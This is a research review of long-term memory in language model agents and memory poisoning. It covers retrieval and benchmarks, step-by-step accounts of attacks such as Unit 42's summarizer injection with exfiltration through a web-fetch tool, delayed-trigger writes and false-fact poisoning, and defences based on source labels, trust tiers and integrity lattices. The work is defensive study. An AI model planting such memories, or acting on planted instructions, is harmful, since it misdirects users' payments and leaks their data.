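# Memory retrieval in language model agents: source labels, trust tiers, hybrid search and the quarantine of web content

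## What an agent's memory is and how it can be turned against its user

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as searching the web, answering an email or paying an invoice, and ordinary software carries them out. The model retains nothing between sessions, so any information it uses from earlier sessions has to be in its context window, the text it can process at one time. Agents that work for the same person over weeks or months therefore usually have a memory store of saved entries, mostly short notes in plain language, that they can search in later sessions.

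Memory makes agents much more useful, but it also means that a sentence saved from a stranger's web page can appear weeks later beside the user's own instructions, for example while the agent is working out where to send money.

### Writing, retrieving and acting

Agent memory works as a loop, which Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes as a pair of equations. Without the terms for goals and rewards they are:

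a = π(x, R(M, x))

M′ = U(M, x, a, o)

Here x is the new input (such as a user's message or the result of a tool call), M is the memory store, R is the search that picks out entries relevant to x, and π is the model, which produces the action a. The environment returns a result o, and the update function U turns the old store into a new one, M′. In a well-designed system, U appends entries, summarizes, removes duplicates, settles contradictions and sometimes deletes. The store shapes the agent's actions, which in turn determine what goes into the store, so errors can compound. Du warns that one bad write can pollute the store "for many steps downstream".

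A memory entry can affect the model only when the system copies it into the model's context. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) distinguishes everything that survives a session from the portion copied into context at a given step. Products copy entries in different ways. ChatGPT's memory feature put saved memories into the opening text of the chat, according to *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, a 2024 post on Embrace The Red by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Other agents search the store and copy only what matches. According to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), text planted in a memory that loads every time is certain to come back, whereas text planted in documents or emails comes back only if a later query retrieves it. Text planted in a memory store that the agent searches also comes back only if a query retrieves it.

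An agent could skip the memory store and keep its whole history in the context window, which in some models now holds a million tokens (word fragments) or more. On accuracy alone, there is a strong case for this. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compared giving the model GPT-5-mini the full record of past conversations with giving it a set of facts extracted from them by Mem0, an open-source memory system. The model scored 33 and 35 percentage points higher with the full record on two standard recall tests. On a third test, about users' stable traits and preferences, the gap was 7 points. The extraction had reduced about 101,600 tokens of conversation to about 2,900, and details were lost. A flat list of facts is a fairly simple design, so a better memory system would presumably lose less.

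One reason to keep a separate store is that it can be cheaper. In the same experiments, building the memory cost about 4.4 cents once per conversation, and each question after that cost about 0.13 cents, compared with 2.9 cents for a question put to the full history. Even with the 90% discount that model providers give on repeated text, the memory became cheaper after about ten turns at a length of 100,000 tokens.

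When the history outgrows any window, the usual remedy is to summarize the older parts repeatedly, but Du notes that rare details tend to disappear in the process. In his example, an instruction from day one never to call the production database directly survives the first summary but is gone by the third. Even text that does fit may not help, because models overlook things in long contexts. *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls the window "an unreliable substrate for state" for this reason. Doing work that spans sessions is also harder than answering questions about a transcript. Du reports that on MemoryArena, a test whose tasks depend on earlier sessions, replacing an active memory with a long context cut task completion from over 80% to roughly 45%.

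A full history would be no safer, because somebody still has to save the transcript between sessions, and it would also contain the hostile web page.

### How the agent finds an entry, and how entries change

Most searches return a fixed number k of the best-scoring entries, which is called top-k retrieval. The scores come from dense retrieval, lexical retrieval, or hybrid retrieval, which combines the results of both. Dense retrieval uses embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a separate model produces from each text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit used lists of 1,536 numbers, compared them by the angle between them, and took the twenty closest facts. Dense retrieval can match "where do I send the money for the leaflets?" to a note about a printer's bank account, although the two share hardly any words. Lexical retrieval looks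 for shared words, usually scored with a formula called BM25, and suits searches for names and invoice numbers.

However it is measured, similarity is only a stand-in for usefulness. Du notes that when a user asks "Why did that crash?", the agent needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may look nothing like the question. The limit k also matters for security, because an attacker's entry only has to rank in the top k to be retrieved, and each planted entry that gets in may push out a genuine one.

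Saved entries can also change through consolidation, which means summarizing, merging or rewriting stored memories. Du gives the example of a user who corrects a date format on January 5, January 12 and February 1. The system turns the three episodes into one general entry: the user prefers DD/MM/YYYY. The new entry is shorter and easier to find, but it leaves out the dates and occasions of the corrections, so its origin can't be checked unless the software keeps a separate record.

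### Indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning

Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an agent reads while doing a task. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains a command addressed to the model, perhaps in invisible text. The attack works because the user's request and the page both reach the model as text, with no dependable boundary between instructions to follow and data to read.

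Memory poisoning means getting a harmful instruction or a false fact stored so that it affects later sessions. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia, interviewed in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), says that the effect of an injection typically ends with the conversation, while a planted memory may come back weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with. This makes detection harder, because the page that planted the memory is closed long before the agent acts on it. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a monitor that examines one turn at a time cannot see both the page and the action.

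The problem is about as old as agents with tools. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, and one of their demonstrations involved memory. They gave a mock chat application a simple store for notes and exposed it to an injection that made the model save part of the attack there. After a reset, the application behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, which triggered the attack again. The payload was harmless and made the model talk like a pirate. In May 2024, Rehberger showed a similar attack on a real product when he got ChatGPT to save false memories from a Google document and from an uploaded image. Web pages also worked, but less reliably. OpenAI closed his report as a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability. OODA Loop's *New hack uses prompt injection to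 corrupt Gemini's long-term memory* describes how he later planted lasting memories in Google's Gemini. Meanwhile, academic attacks came to need less and less access. According to the survey by Lin and colleagues, AgentPoison (2024) requires the ability to write into the agent's store, MINJA (2025) needs only ordinary queries, and eTAMP (2026) needs only a web page that the agent visits while working.

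### An instruction or a false fact

A planted memory can be an instruction, such as "always copy invoices to this address", or a false statement, such as "the supplier's account is now X". In Rehberger's follow-up on Embrace The Red, *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to load an invisible image from the attacker's server in every later chat. The image's address contained the user's words, so the attacker received everything the user typed from then on. OpenAI closed this leak in the macOS application in September 2024, but websites could still write memories.

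A false fact is in some ways worse than an instruction because it can be harder to detect. An instruction in the middle of a web page looks out of place, which gives a filter a way to detect it, but "The supplier's account is now X" is exactly what a genuine supplier would write after changing banks. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) faults an earlier defence for medical-record agents because its evaluation used poison that carried instructions, which the defence's moderation filter could detect.

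Instructions can also be hard to judge. *MemHarmBench* (2026) points out that a standing preference may be legitimate if the user authorized it and illegitimate if an outsider injected it. The wording of "Copy all invoices to accounts@…" doesn't show which it is, so a defence has to check who supplied the text.

Finding out afterwards which memory the agent used doesn't help much either. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what influenced an action from what justified it, and a false memory can cause an action "while supporting nothing". For example, a log showing that a payment relied on a saved account number is not evidence that the number was right.

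### Two suppliers

Suppose an assistant pays the bills of a small firm. The user once typed in the account of one supplier, Alder Paper. The account of another, Birch Freight, arrived only in an email from Birch, which the assistant read and saved. Some time later the assistant looks up delivery times and lands on a web page claiming that both companies have changed banks. The page gives a new account, which belongs to the attacker, and the assistant saves that as well. The store now holds four entries:

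| Entry | Source | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Alder Paper's account ends in 318 | The user | Yes |
| Alder Paper's account ends in 907 | Web page | No |
| Birch Freight's account ends in 552 | Email from Birch | Yes |
| Birch Freight's account ends in 907 | Web page | No |

The last column is of course missing from the real store.

A month later the user asks the assistant to pay both invoices. Ranking what the user said above everything else gives the right answer for Alder. That rule doesn't help with Birch, because the user never said anything about Birch's account. Both entries for Birch are untrusted content, meaning text that came from outside the user and the system. If the assistant ignores all such text, it cannot pay Birch, and if it accepts all of it, it may pay the attacker. The rule can also give the wrong answer for Alder, since companies do change banks and the genuine notice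 will probably come by email.

### What to measure

A memory system has to find the right memory and reject planted ones. These aims conflict, since an empty store would be safe from planted memories but would have nothing useful to retrieve.

The usual measures for the first aim are recall and answer accuracy. Recall is the share of needed entries that the search returns for a question; Recall@5 counts only the top five results. Answer accuracy is the share of questions that the agent answers correctly. The usual measure for the second aim is attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker intended. In the example, an attempt succeeds if money reaches the account ending in 907.

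Attack success rates are comparable only if they count the same event. A planted entry must get into the store, be retrieved in a later session and change what the agent does, and it can fail at any of these steps. *MemoryDojo* (2026) reports the first two steps separately. Its insertion success rate measures whether the entry is in the store after the session that delivered it, and its retrieval success rate covers all later sessions. A high rate for either step does not mean that the entry changed what the agent did.

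The more serious shortcoming is that an assistant which refuses to pay anybody has an attack success rate of zero. *Utility Under Attack* therefore argues for measuring utility retained, the share of a memory's normal accuracy that remains under an attack or a defence. If an agent normally answers 80 questions in 100 correctly, and 60 with a defence switched on, it has retained 75% of its utility. The measure also captures damage the attacker may not have intended. Suppose the false entries crowd Birch's email out of the search results, and the assistant gives up because it finds nothing it can rely on. The attack counts as a failure because no money went to the wrong person, even though Birch has not been paid.

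### The usual recall tests

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 questions, each with its own chat history between a user and an assistant. A history has about 50 sessions, or 115,000 tokens, in the standard version and 500 sessions in a larger one. The questions cover details from a single session, facts scattered over several, dates, information that the user later updated, and things the user never mentioned, for which the right response is to say that the answer is unknown. The simulated user is designed to mention the relevant facts in passing, for example by revealing the purchase of a new car while asking for help with car insurance. A language model marks the answers, and its marks agreed with those of human experts more than 97% of the time.

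Because annotators marked where each answer lies, the test measures recall as well as accuracy, and higher recall does not always improve accuracy. In one configuration, returning ten sessions instead of five raised recall from 73% to 86%, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 71% to 70%. Even when the model received exactly the right sessions, presenting them poorly lowered its accuracy by up to ten points.

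LoCoMo, from *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024), uses conversations between two simulated people with invented personalities and life events. Human annotators corrected the conversations, which span up to 35 sessions but are much shorter than LongMemEval's histories. The release that researchers now use has ten conversations and 1,986 questions, but some papers don't use all the questions. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026), for instance, leaves out the 446 "adversarial" ones, which are trick questions about the conversation rather than attempts to tamper with the memory, and scores the remaining 1,540. LoCoMo scores from different papers may therefore not be directly comparable.

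The same goes for LongMemEval, and this affects how far a good score can be trusted. When a LongMemEval user moves house or changes jobs, the later statement is correct, so a memory system that ranks the newest entry first will do well on such questions. In the store with the two suppliers, that system would rank the attacker's entries first, because they are the newest.

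## How a web page becomes a memory and then an action

Before the false account number saved for Alder and Birch could misdirect a payment, the model had to retrieve it and rely on it while a payment tool was available. Anyone defending an agent should trace the whole route from web page to action through their own system before choosing a defence. For example, better ranking of search results does not protect an agent that loads its whole memory at the start of every session.

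### One attack from start to finish

In October 2025, Royce Lu and Jay Chen of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack step by step in *When AI Remembers Too Much*. They built a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for making agents, and switched on its memory feature. At the end of each session, the service has a language model summarize the conversation, then copies the summary into the system instructions for that user's later sessions, for up to 365 days.

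The victim asks the assistant to read a web page about national parks, using a link from the attacker. The page contains invisible text. The assistant answers the question about parks normally, because the hidden text targets the summarizer instead of the conversation. The summarizer receives a transcript that includes the whole page, and the hidden text imitates the transcript's formatting, so part of the hidden text seems to belong to the summarizer's instructions. The summary then lists the attacker's instructions as a topic alongside the victim's travel plans.

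Several days later the user returns to book a trip. The assistant books it correctly, but it also uses the tool that it normally reads web pages with to request an address on the attacker's server, with the booking details written into the address. Any tool that can request an arbitrary address can also send data, but an audit could easily miss this because a tool for reading sounds harmless.

Lu and Chen did not enable Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's filter for prompt attacks. Amazon replied that switching the filter on easily mitigates the problem, and Unit 42 agrees that Bedrock's built-in protections can stop this particular attack. The demonstration therefore shows that the route from web page to memory to action exists in a minimally protected agent, but it does not show how often an attack would succeed.

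### Four ways into the store

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which agents write to long-term memory. The channels differ in what triggers the write and what determines its content.

1. In an explicit write, text in the agent's context contains a command to save something, and the agent saves it as given. One example is a web page with a command to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication.
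2. In a policy-driven write, the system prompt contains a standing request to save relevant information, and the model judges what qualifies. The page about Alder and Birch could get in this way without containing any command. The paper's example is a document that presents a fake help-desk site as the normal place to re-enter Wi-Fi credentials.
3. In a compaction-driven write, the agent summarizes its history because the context is full or the session has ended. A document might state in several different phrasings that returning users don't need two-factor authentication, and the summarizer may take the repetition as a sign of importance. Unit 42's attack also used this channel.
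4. In an experience-to-procedure write, the agent turns a task it has just completed into a reusable skill. If a file describes a successful set-up in which one step fetched settings from the attacker's server, the agent may make that step part of the skill and repeat it each time.

In one variant of the first channel, the command takes effect only when the user says "yes" or "sure" to some ordinary question. The assistant can update its memory long after it reads the command. In June, Microsoft (2026) described a hypothetical case, based on reports from Rehberger and two other researchers, in which an assistant reads a hostile document and takes no immediate action. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the memory update. An investigator who checked only that second conversation would not find the document.

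To measure how well these attacks work, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 test cases, and ran it on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw stored the planted text in 34% of cases on average and Hermes in 67%. The paper calls this an attack success rate, although it counts only writes. Once stored, the text influenced a later session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% in Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

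The paper attributes the gap to design. Hermes saves more freely, summarizes sooner, and copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. The difference was largest for false statements that contained no command, which OpenClaw stored in 8% of cases and Hermes in 64.5%. OpenClaw does not create skills, so it lacks the fourth channel and needs no defence for it.

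Plain statements were also harder to filter. The best of four prompt-injection detectors caught 84% of attacks with recognizable command patterns or repetition, but only 42.5% of those without. The attack success rates come from a single model, and in the web, email and Slack cases the researchers had already marked the hostile text as untrusted external data. An agent that fetches a page itself may see no such label, so attacks could well succeed more often in practice.

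### From the store to a later task

*MemoryDojo* examines what happens after content is written to memory, and compares memory systems under the same attack objectives. It contains 155 trajectories. In each, one agent carries out a series of tasks in separate sessions that share a memory. The tasks come from AgentDojo, an older benchmark for prompt injection, and cover four domains: office work, travel, banking and Slack. Of these trajectories, 93 stay within one domain and 31 mix all four. The remaining 31 use the same mixed tasks but add a long history of ordinary conversations beforehand.

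After each session, the memory system processes material that includes the tool results. The attacker can add text to only one tool result per run, normally in the first session. In banking, for example, the attacker tries to make the agent send $10 to the attacker's account.

The benchmark's insertion rate counts a run even if the store holds only a reworded or partial version of the planted text. The retrieval rate is the share of later tasks, pooled over all runs, in which the memory system returned some of that text. Later-task reach is the share of those tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. A separate per-run rate counts a run as affected if the agent did so at least once.

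The results below are for GPT-5.6-Luna in single-domain trajectories, with planted text that nobody had tuned to the memory system.

| System | What retrieval returns | Inserted | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on when retrieved | Later-task reach | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Session notes and linked notes | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | Facts about relations between entities | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
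| Letta | An always-loaded core plus search results | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | Extracted facts and the sessions linked to them | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

Later-task reach is the retrieval rate multiplied by the rate at which the agent acts on what it retrieves:

A-MEM: 0.898 × 0.234 = 0.21

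Graphiti: 0.334 × 0.232 = 0.078

Unlike the MPBench figures, the retrieval rate here already includes the runs in which the store never held the text, so it should not be multiplied by the insertion rate. For Mem0, the correct result is 0.567 × 0.139 = 0.079. Multiplying again by the insertion rate of 0.608 would count the failed insertions twice and give 0.048.

After retrieving the planted text, the agent acted on it about 23% of the time in each of four of the five systems. Differences among those four in how often the planted text led to an action therefore come almost entirely from retrieval. Mem0, the fifth system, had a different rate of acting on retrieved text, and in about 39% of runs its fact extraction kept none of the planted text.

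Graphiti stored the planted text in 98% of runs but returned it in only 33% of later tasks. It saves each session as an "episode" and also extracts entities and the relations between them into a graph. The search the benchmark used returns up to ten of those relation facts, but not the episode text. In one banking run the researchers inspected, the stored episode contained the exact planted text, but the facts returned for the query omitted it.

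This protection is a by-product of how the search works, and a different search setting could remove it. Memora also stores facts and episodes, but it can follow links from a retrieved fact to the session it came from. In one example, it followed a link from a harmless fact to a poisoned session that the search had not returned.

These results don't clearly show whether Graphiti's narrower retrieval makes it less useful. Graphiti completed 80% of the ordinary tasks in this test, more than any other system. But in the test with long histories, it correctly answered 70% of questions about past conversations, compared with 77% for A-MEM and 75% for Memora.

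Which system looks safer also depends on the measure. Letta had fewer affected runs than Graphiti (17% against 25%) but twice the later-task reach. Attacks on Letta apparently succeeded less often but then influenced many more tasks, as one would expect if the text got into the core that Letta loads every time. For an assistant that pays bills, the share of affected runs may matter more, since even one wrong payment can cause harm.

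Planted text also spread to new memory entries. If an agent retrieves an instruction and obeys it, the memory system may save a record of what the agent did, and that record can contain the instruction. In about 40% of the A-MEM tasks that retrieved planted text, at least one of the returned entries was a later copy or rewrite of it, compared with 18% for Graphiti.

These rates are all for fairly ordinary text. When another model refined the wording against each memory system, later-task reach rose in all five, by between 1.6 percentage points (Graphiti) and 31 points (Letta). Most of Letta's increase came from the agent acting on the text more often once it was retrieved. The first table is therefore a poor guide to how these systems would fare against a determined attacker.

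### When the store is already full

An assistant accumulates memories the longer it is used. To test whether this matters, *MemoryDojo* loads an average of 48 ordinary conversations, about 500 messages in all, before the mixed-domain tasks begin. The table compares these runs with runs of the same tasks that start with an empty memory.

| System | Retrieved, empty start | Retrieved, long history | Reach, empty start | Reach, long history |
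|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% | 38.0% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 55.7% | 7.9% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% | 19.4% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 74.4% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 5.3% |

Insertion rates hardly changed, so the history did not keep the text out. It gave the text more competition when the system searched. In Letta, which had the highest reach from an empty start, the attack stopped working altogether. The researchers suggest that existing memories influenced what Letta promoted to its core and how it summarized new material. (Reach is lower here than in the single-domain runs even without a history, partly because an instruction about bank transfers has less to do with a task about hotels.)

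A long history does not reliably protect an agent. In Memora, the agent carried out the attacker's objective at least once in 45% of runs that started with a long history, compared with 60% of runs that started with an empty memory. The conversations used as history came from a general chat benchmark and had little to do with the tasks. The assistant that pays Birch Freight might have thousands of memories, but only two of them give an account number for Birch. A search for that number will probably return both, however much else is in the store.

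### Why an agent acts on some memories and not others

In *MemoryDojo*, most retrievals of untuned text did not lead to the attacker's action, and the model made a large difference. With the refined text, Letta running on GLM-5.3-Flash returned the planted material in every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15% of them. Graphiti with GPT-5.4-mini returned it in 38% of tasks, and the agent acted on it in 0.3%. A low rate of attacker actions can come from the model as much as from the memory system, so replacing the model could raise it.

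How the agent recorded the text also seems to matter. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) includes a small experiment in which an agent read an attack and later had to write and send a status email. With two models, GPT-5.6-sol and Haiku 4.5, the agent leaked data in 11 of the 17 runs where its memory held an unqualified instruction to forward information. It leaked none in the other 23 runs, where its memory held a request for verification, a warning, or no record of the attacker's address. The paper calls this an association because the agent chose the wording itself, and whatever led it to write a warning may also have made it less likely to leak.

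*Bad Memory* (2026) found that models that refused a malicious instruction sometimes left it in memory, where a later session or a weaker model could still act on it. Some agents removed the text or added their own security rules, while others moved risky instructions to places that the system trusted more.

Agents can also act on planted text at rates much higher than 23%. In *MemHarmBench*, they followed a planted rule in 59% to 76% of later tasks, depending on the agent and model. The conditions favoured the attacker. The first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention, the researchers designed each later task so that the rule would apply, and the figures cover only cases where the complete rule was in memory. *MemoryDojo*, by contrast, counts later tasks whether or not the planted text was relevant to them.

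On average across the four configurations, the agent adopted the attacker's choice, finished the task and showed no odd behaviour along the way in 56% of eligible episodes. A monitor that checks for failed tasks or agents repeating the same steps would miss these episodes. In one of the benchmark's examples, an imported note changes the recipient of a reimbursement from one company to another. The agent later produces the expense summary the user asked for, complete and in good order but with the wrong recipient.

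### Abuse outside the laboratory

Researchers carried out all the attacks above on their own systems. There is also evidence of abuse by others, mostly of attempts. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers two reports from April 2026, by Google and the security company Forcepoint, on hidden commands in public web pages. Google searched a repository of two to three billion crawled pages a month. Finding a command on a page does not show that any agent obeyed it, let alone saved it.

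The TrapDoor campaign targeted the standing instructions of coding assistants. According to Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026), researchers at the security company Socket found more than 34 malicious software packages posing as developer tools. The packages harvested passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and planted modified versions of the project files that guide assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor. Such a file works much like a memory that loads every time. None of the four channels covers this attack, because malicious software that can write the file directly doesn't need to get a model to save anything.

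The clearest case of outsiders trying to write to the memories of ordinary users' assistants is what Microsoft (2026) calls AI Recommendation Poisoning, which it reported in February. Over 60 days, its researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant promotional memories. The links were typically behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The senders were real businesses using freely available tools, and one of the companies sold security products.

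Microsoft counted attempts, and says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. In several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. The serious harms in the report, such as a business owner losing the company's reserves on a recommended cryptocurrency platform, are hypothetical. A more immediate worry is that an assistant that trusts a whole site may also trust its comments section, where anyone can write.

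These links also make it hard to tell who wrote a request. The company wrote it, but the assistant received it as a message from the user, who had clicked a button to get a summary. Software that records only which channel a message came through would save the company's advertisement as something the user said.

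## Labelling each memory by source, and what checking its content can add

When it saves a memory, the software has to record who wrote it as well as how it arrived. Otherwise it can't later distinguish the promotional text behind "Summarize with AI" buttons from what the user really said, because the wording doesn't show the source. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, give the example "The user lives in Seattle". This reads the same whether it came from the user or a third party, but only the user's own statement could justify changing the user's profile.

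### A record for each entry

The table shows a possible record for three of the four entries in the store with the two suppliers, with made-up dates and identifiers.

| Field | Alder's account, from the user | Birch's account, from Birch's email | Birch's account, from the web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Alder Paper's account ends in 318 | Birch Freight's account ends in 552 | Birch Freight's account ends in 907 |
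| Source channel | User message | Email | Web page |
| Document identifier | Message 1041 | Email 2207 | Page 3318 |
| Author | The user | Birch's billing office (verified address) | Unknown |
| Time saved | 3 March | 17 March | 2 April |
| Parent entries | None | None | None |
| Trust tier | Trusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Expiry | None | 15 June | 1 July |

The tier depends only on the source, so both Birch entries are untrusted, even though one is true. The fourth entry, the false one for Alder, differs from the false Birch entry only in its content. Both false entries carry the page's identifier, so anyone who discovers the fraud can find and delete them together.

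The author field should name a sender only if the mail system has verified the address, because anyone can put Birch's name on an email. Even then, someone else may have broken into Birch's mailbox. Parent entries are the existing memories that the software used to make a new one. If the assistant summarizes its suppliers' accounts, for example, the summary should list every entry the assistant used.

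A memory from a genuine source can still be out of date, so expiry is a separate matter from source. *TRACE* (2026), on memory in groups of agents, gives the example of an authentic booking confirmation that remains traceable after somebody cancels the booking. An expiry date also limits how long a planted entry can stay in memory, but it removes genuine entries too. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) ran six models as a back-office assistant through 60 simulated sessions. Under the full defence, untrusted entries expired after 20 sessions. With no attack and no defence, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick always had the details they needed. With no attack and the full defence, they lacked a needed detail in 2%, 1% and 4% of requests respectively.

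The software should keep these fields outside the entry's text, where the model can't rewrite them. *MemLineage* (2026) also protects the trust label cryptographically, so tampering can be detected. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of such protection in the work they surveyed. Cryptographic protection helps against someone who can edit the store, but not against a false statement that was stored in the normal way and labelled correctly.

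### Why the software has to set the label

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes a defence in which the software around the model labels each entry's origin according to the channel it arrived on, never its content. The label records whether the entry came from the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or any other source. If the model chose the label after reading the text, the fraudulent page could influence the choice with a line such as "Confirmed by the account holder". *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats an author's name or a request to remember something as ordinary content when it appears inside a document.

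Louck tested how much the defence depends on labelling memories by origin. The complete defence, which also blocks actions that rest on untrusted memories, stopped every attack on eight models. When Louck removed only the origin labels, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence: 44% of blatant attacks, 28% of disguised attacks, and 22% of attacks by an attacker who knew how the defence worked.

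Aegis, the open-source memory system that *Utility Under Attack* examines, lets a program that writes to memory give its material any trust level up to the program's own. The program can choose a lower level for material that deserves less trust than the program itself, such as an exchange rate that an accounting tool copied from a website. If programs could choose a higher level, a tool that had been fed hostile text could give that text the same trust as the user's instructions. Choosing a lower level cannot give an attacker more power, though it may make a genuine fact harder to use.

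A source label is only as reliable as the channel the text came through. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the software will label the tool's output as trusted, so Louck wants tools to prove their identity, for example by signing their responses. Prefilled requests are easier to handle, because the software can detect that the text came from a link instead of the keyboard and label it as outside content. But it can't detect where users got the information they provide. Motwani points out that if the assistant asks for an account number, the user might read it out from the attacker's email.

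### From trust levels to permissions

Aegis has five trust levels, each with a number that its search uses to rank results: untrusted (0), unknown (0.5), internal (0.7), privileged (0.85) and system (1). User messages and system configuration are internal or privileged, while web pages, tool outputs and notes from other agents are untrusted. Scoring entries of unknown origin above web content looks risky, because an attacker would benefit from any route on which the software fails to attach a label. Louck's scheme has a safer default, because it treats anything that doesn't arrive on an authenticated channel as untrusted.

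A number such as 0.7 doesn't determine whether an entry may direct a payment. Other schemes base what an entry may do directly on its source.

| Source | Louck | Zhan and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Act | Authorized | Permission |
| A trusted tool | Act | Attested | Description |
| The agent's own notes | Inform | Attested | Lowest level among the inputs |
| Web pages and emails | None | Unendorsed | Description |

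"None" in Louck's scheme means the entry can't cause a consequential action, such as a payment. The assistant may still mention it in an answer, along with its source. Zhan and colleagues separate what a source can attest from what it can authorize. For example, a calendar tool can attest that a time is free, but not that the user wants to book it. The schemes differ most on trusted tools. Louck would let one supply the account number for a payment, whereas Li and colleagues treat tool output like any other outside text.

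Li and colleagues give every claim two levels on one scale, which runs from description through attribute, preference and rule to permission. The kind, κ, reflects what the claim would do if the agent adopted it. The authority, α, is the strongest kind of claim that its source can establish. The claim counts at the lower of the two:

λ = min(κ, α)

Suppose the fraudulent page also contains the sentence "The user has approved account 907 for all payments". Its kind is permission, but a web page has only the authority to describe, so λ is description. The assistant may report that the page contains this claim, but may not treat it as an approval. A claim's kind can also limit λ when the source has full authority. If the user mentions that a colleague likes morning meetings, the claim only describes the colleague, so the assistant doesn't treat it as the user's own preference.

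Birch's genuine email has no more authority than the page. The assistant could quote the account ending in 552 from the email, but could not pay into that account unless the user had explicitly asked it to save the email's details.

Li and colleagues compared their scheme with Louck's on MPBench, the set of memory attacks by Dash and colleagues, using four models. With no defence, attacks succeeded in 11% to 50% of cases, depending on the model. Louck's scheme reduced this to 0.5% to 2.7%, and Li and colleagues' scheme to 1.5% to 6.2%. But when the user had explicitly asked the agent to remember something, the agent later gave the right answer only 2% to 10% of the time under Louck's scheme, compared with 83% to 86% under Li and colleagues' scheme. Louck's own tests showed no loss of legitimate actions. Part of the disagreement may come from how Li and colleagues implemented Louck's scheme,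 since Louck allows untrusted memories to appear in answers.

### The integrity lattice

Taking the minimum is the simplest case of an integrity lattice, an idea from computer security. Denning's lattice model (1976) arranges levels in an order and restricts how information may move between them. Biba's integrity model (1977) uses such an order to protect data from corruption, so low-integrity input may not raise the trust of anything it flows into. When a program combines two inputs, the result gets the highest level that is no higher than either of theirs, which on a single scale is the minimum. A note based on one trusted and one untrusted entry is therefore untrusted, and a hundred copies of the fraudulent page are no more trusted than a single copy.

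Two sources can have separate levels, with neither ranked above the other. In a store that two colleagues share, for example, each person's statements count for that person. A note that draws on both may go only where both sources allow. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for memory that several agents share, applies this rule to access rights by giving a derived entry the intersection of its sources' scopes. It also keeps access rights separate from reliability. An agent without the right to read an entry never sees it, whereas low reliability only lowers the entry's ranking. If a missing right were just a large deduction from the score, an entry that closely matched the query could still get through.

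### Labels for a session or for an entry

Once the model has read an outside document, Motwani's software marks everything the model writes for the rest of that session as untrusted and attaches the document's identifier. This method is simple and hard to evade because nobody has to work out which text influenced which note.

Labelling by session also marks too much. Suppose the assistant read Birch's email and the fraudulent page in the same session. Its note of Birch's real account might then carry the page's identifier too, and deleting everything with that identifier would delete the note. Motwani acknowledges that session labels inflated the measured downside of the defence by an unknown amount.

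To label a memory more precisely, the software must know what was in the model's input when it wrote the note. Li and colleagues record a channel for every sentence. When the user asks the agent to remember something, a model extracts the claim with only the user's sentences in its input, so the claim can have the user's authority. If any outside text was present during the extraction, the claim gets the lowest authority among the inputs. Running the extraction separately takes extra work, but it keeps the user's own statements from being wrongly labelled untrusted.

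Asking the model which source it used would take less work, but hostile text in the context could influence its answer. For this reason, *MemLineage* checks the stored labels before a sensitive action and ignores the model's account of which entries it consulted. Where the software can't separate the inputs, labelling the whole session is safer.

### What content filters detect

Labels treat Birch's email and the fraudulent page alike, so a system might also use a filter that reads each entry and rejects the bad ones. *Utility Under Attack* compares ten configurations: no filter, a simple list of text patterns, three trained detectors, two language models acting as judges, and three versions of the Aegis filter. The first three stages of the Aegis filter check the format, look for passwords and other secrets, and apply rules for injected commands, and stage 4 consults a language model.

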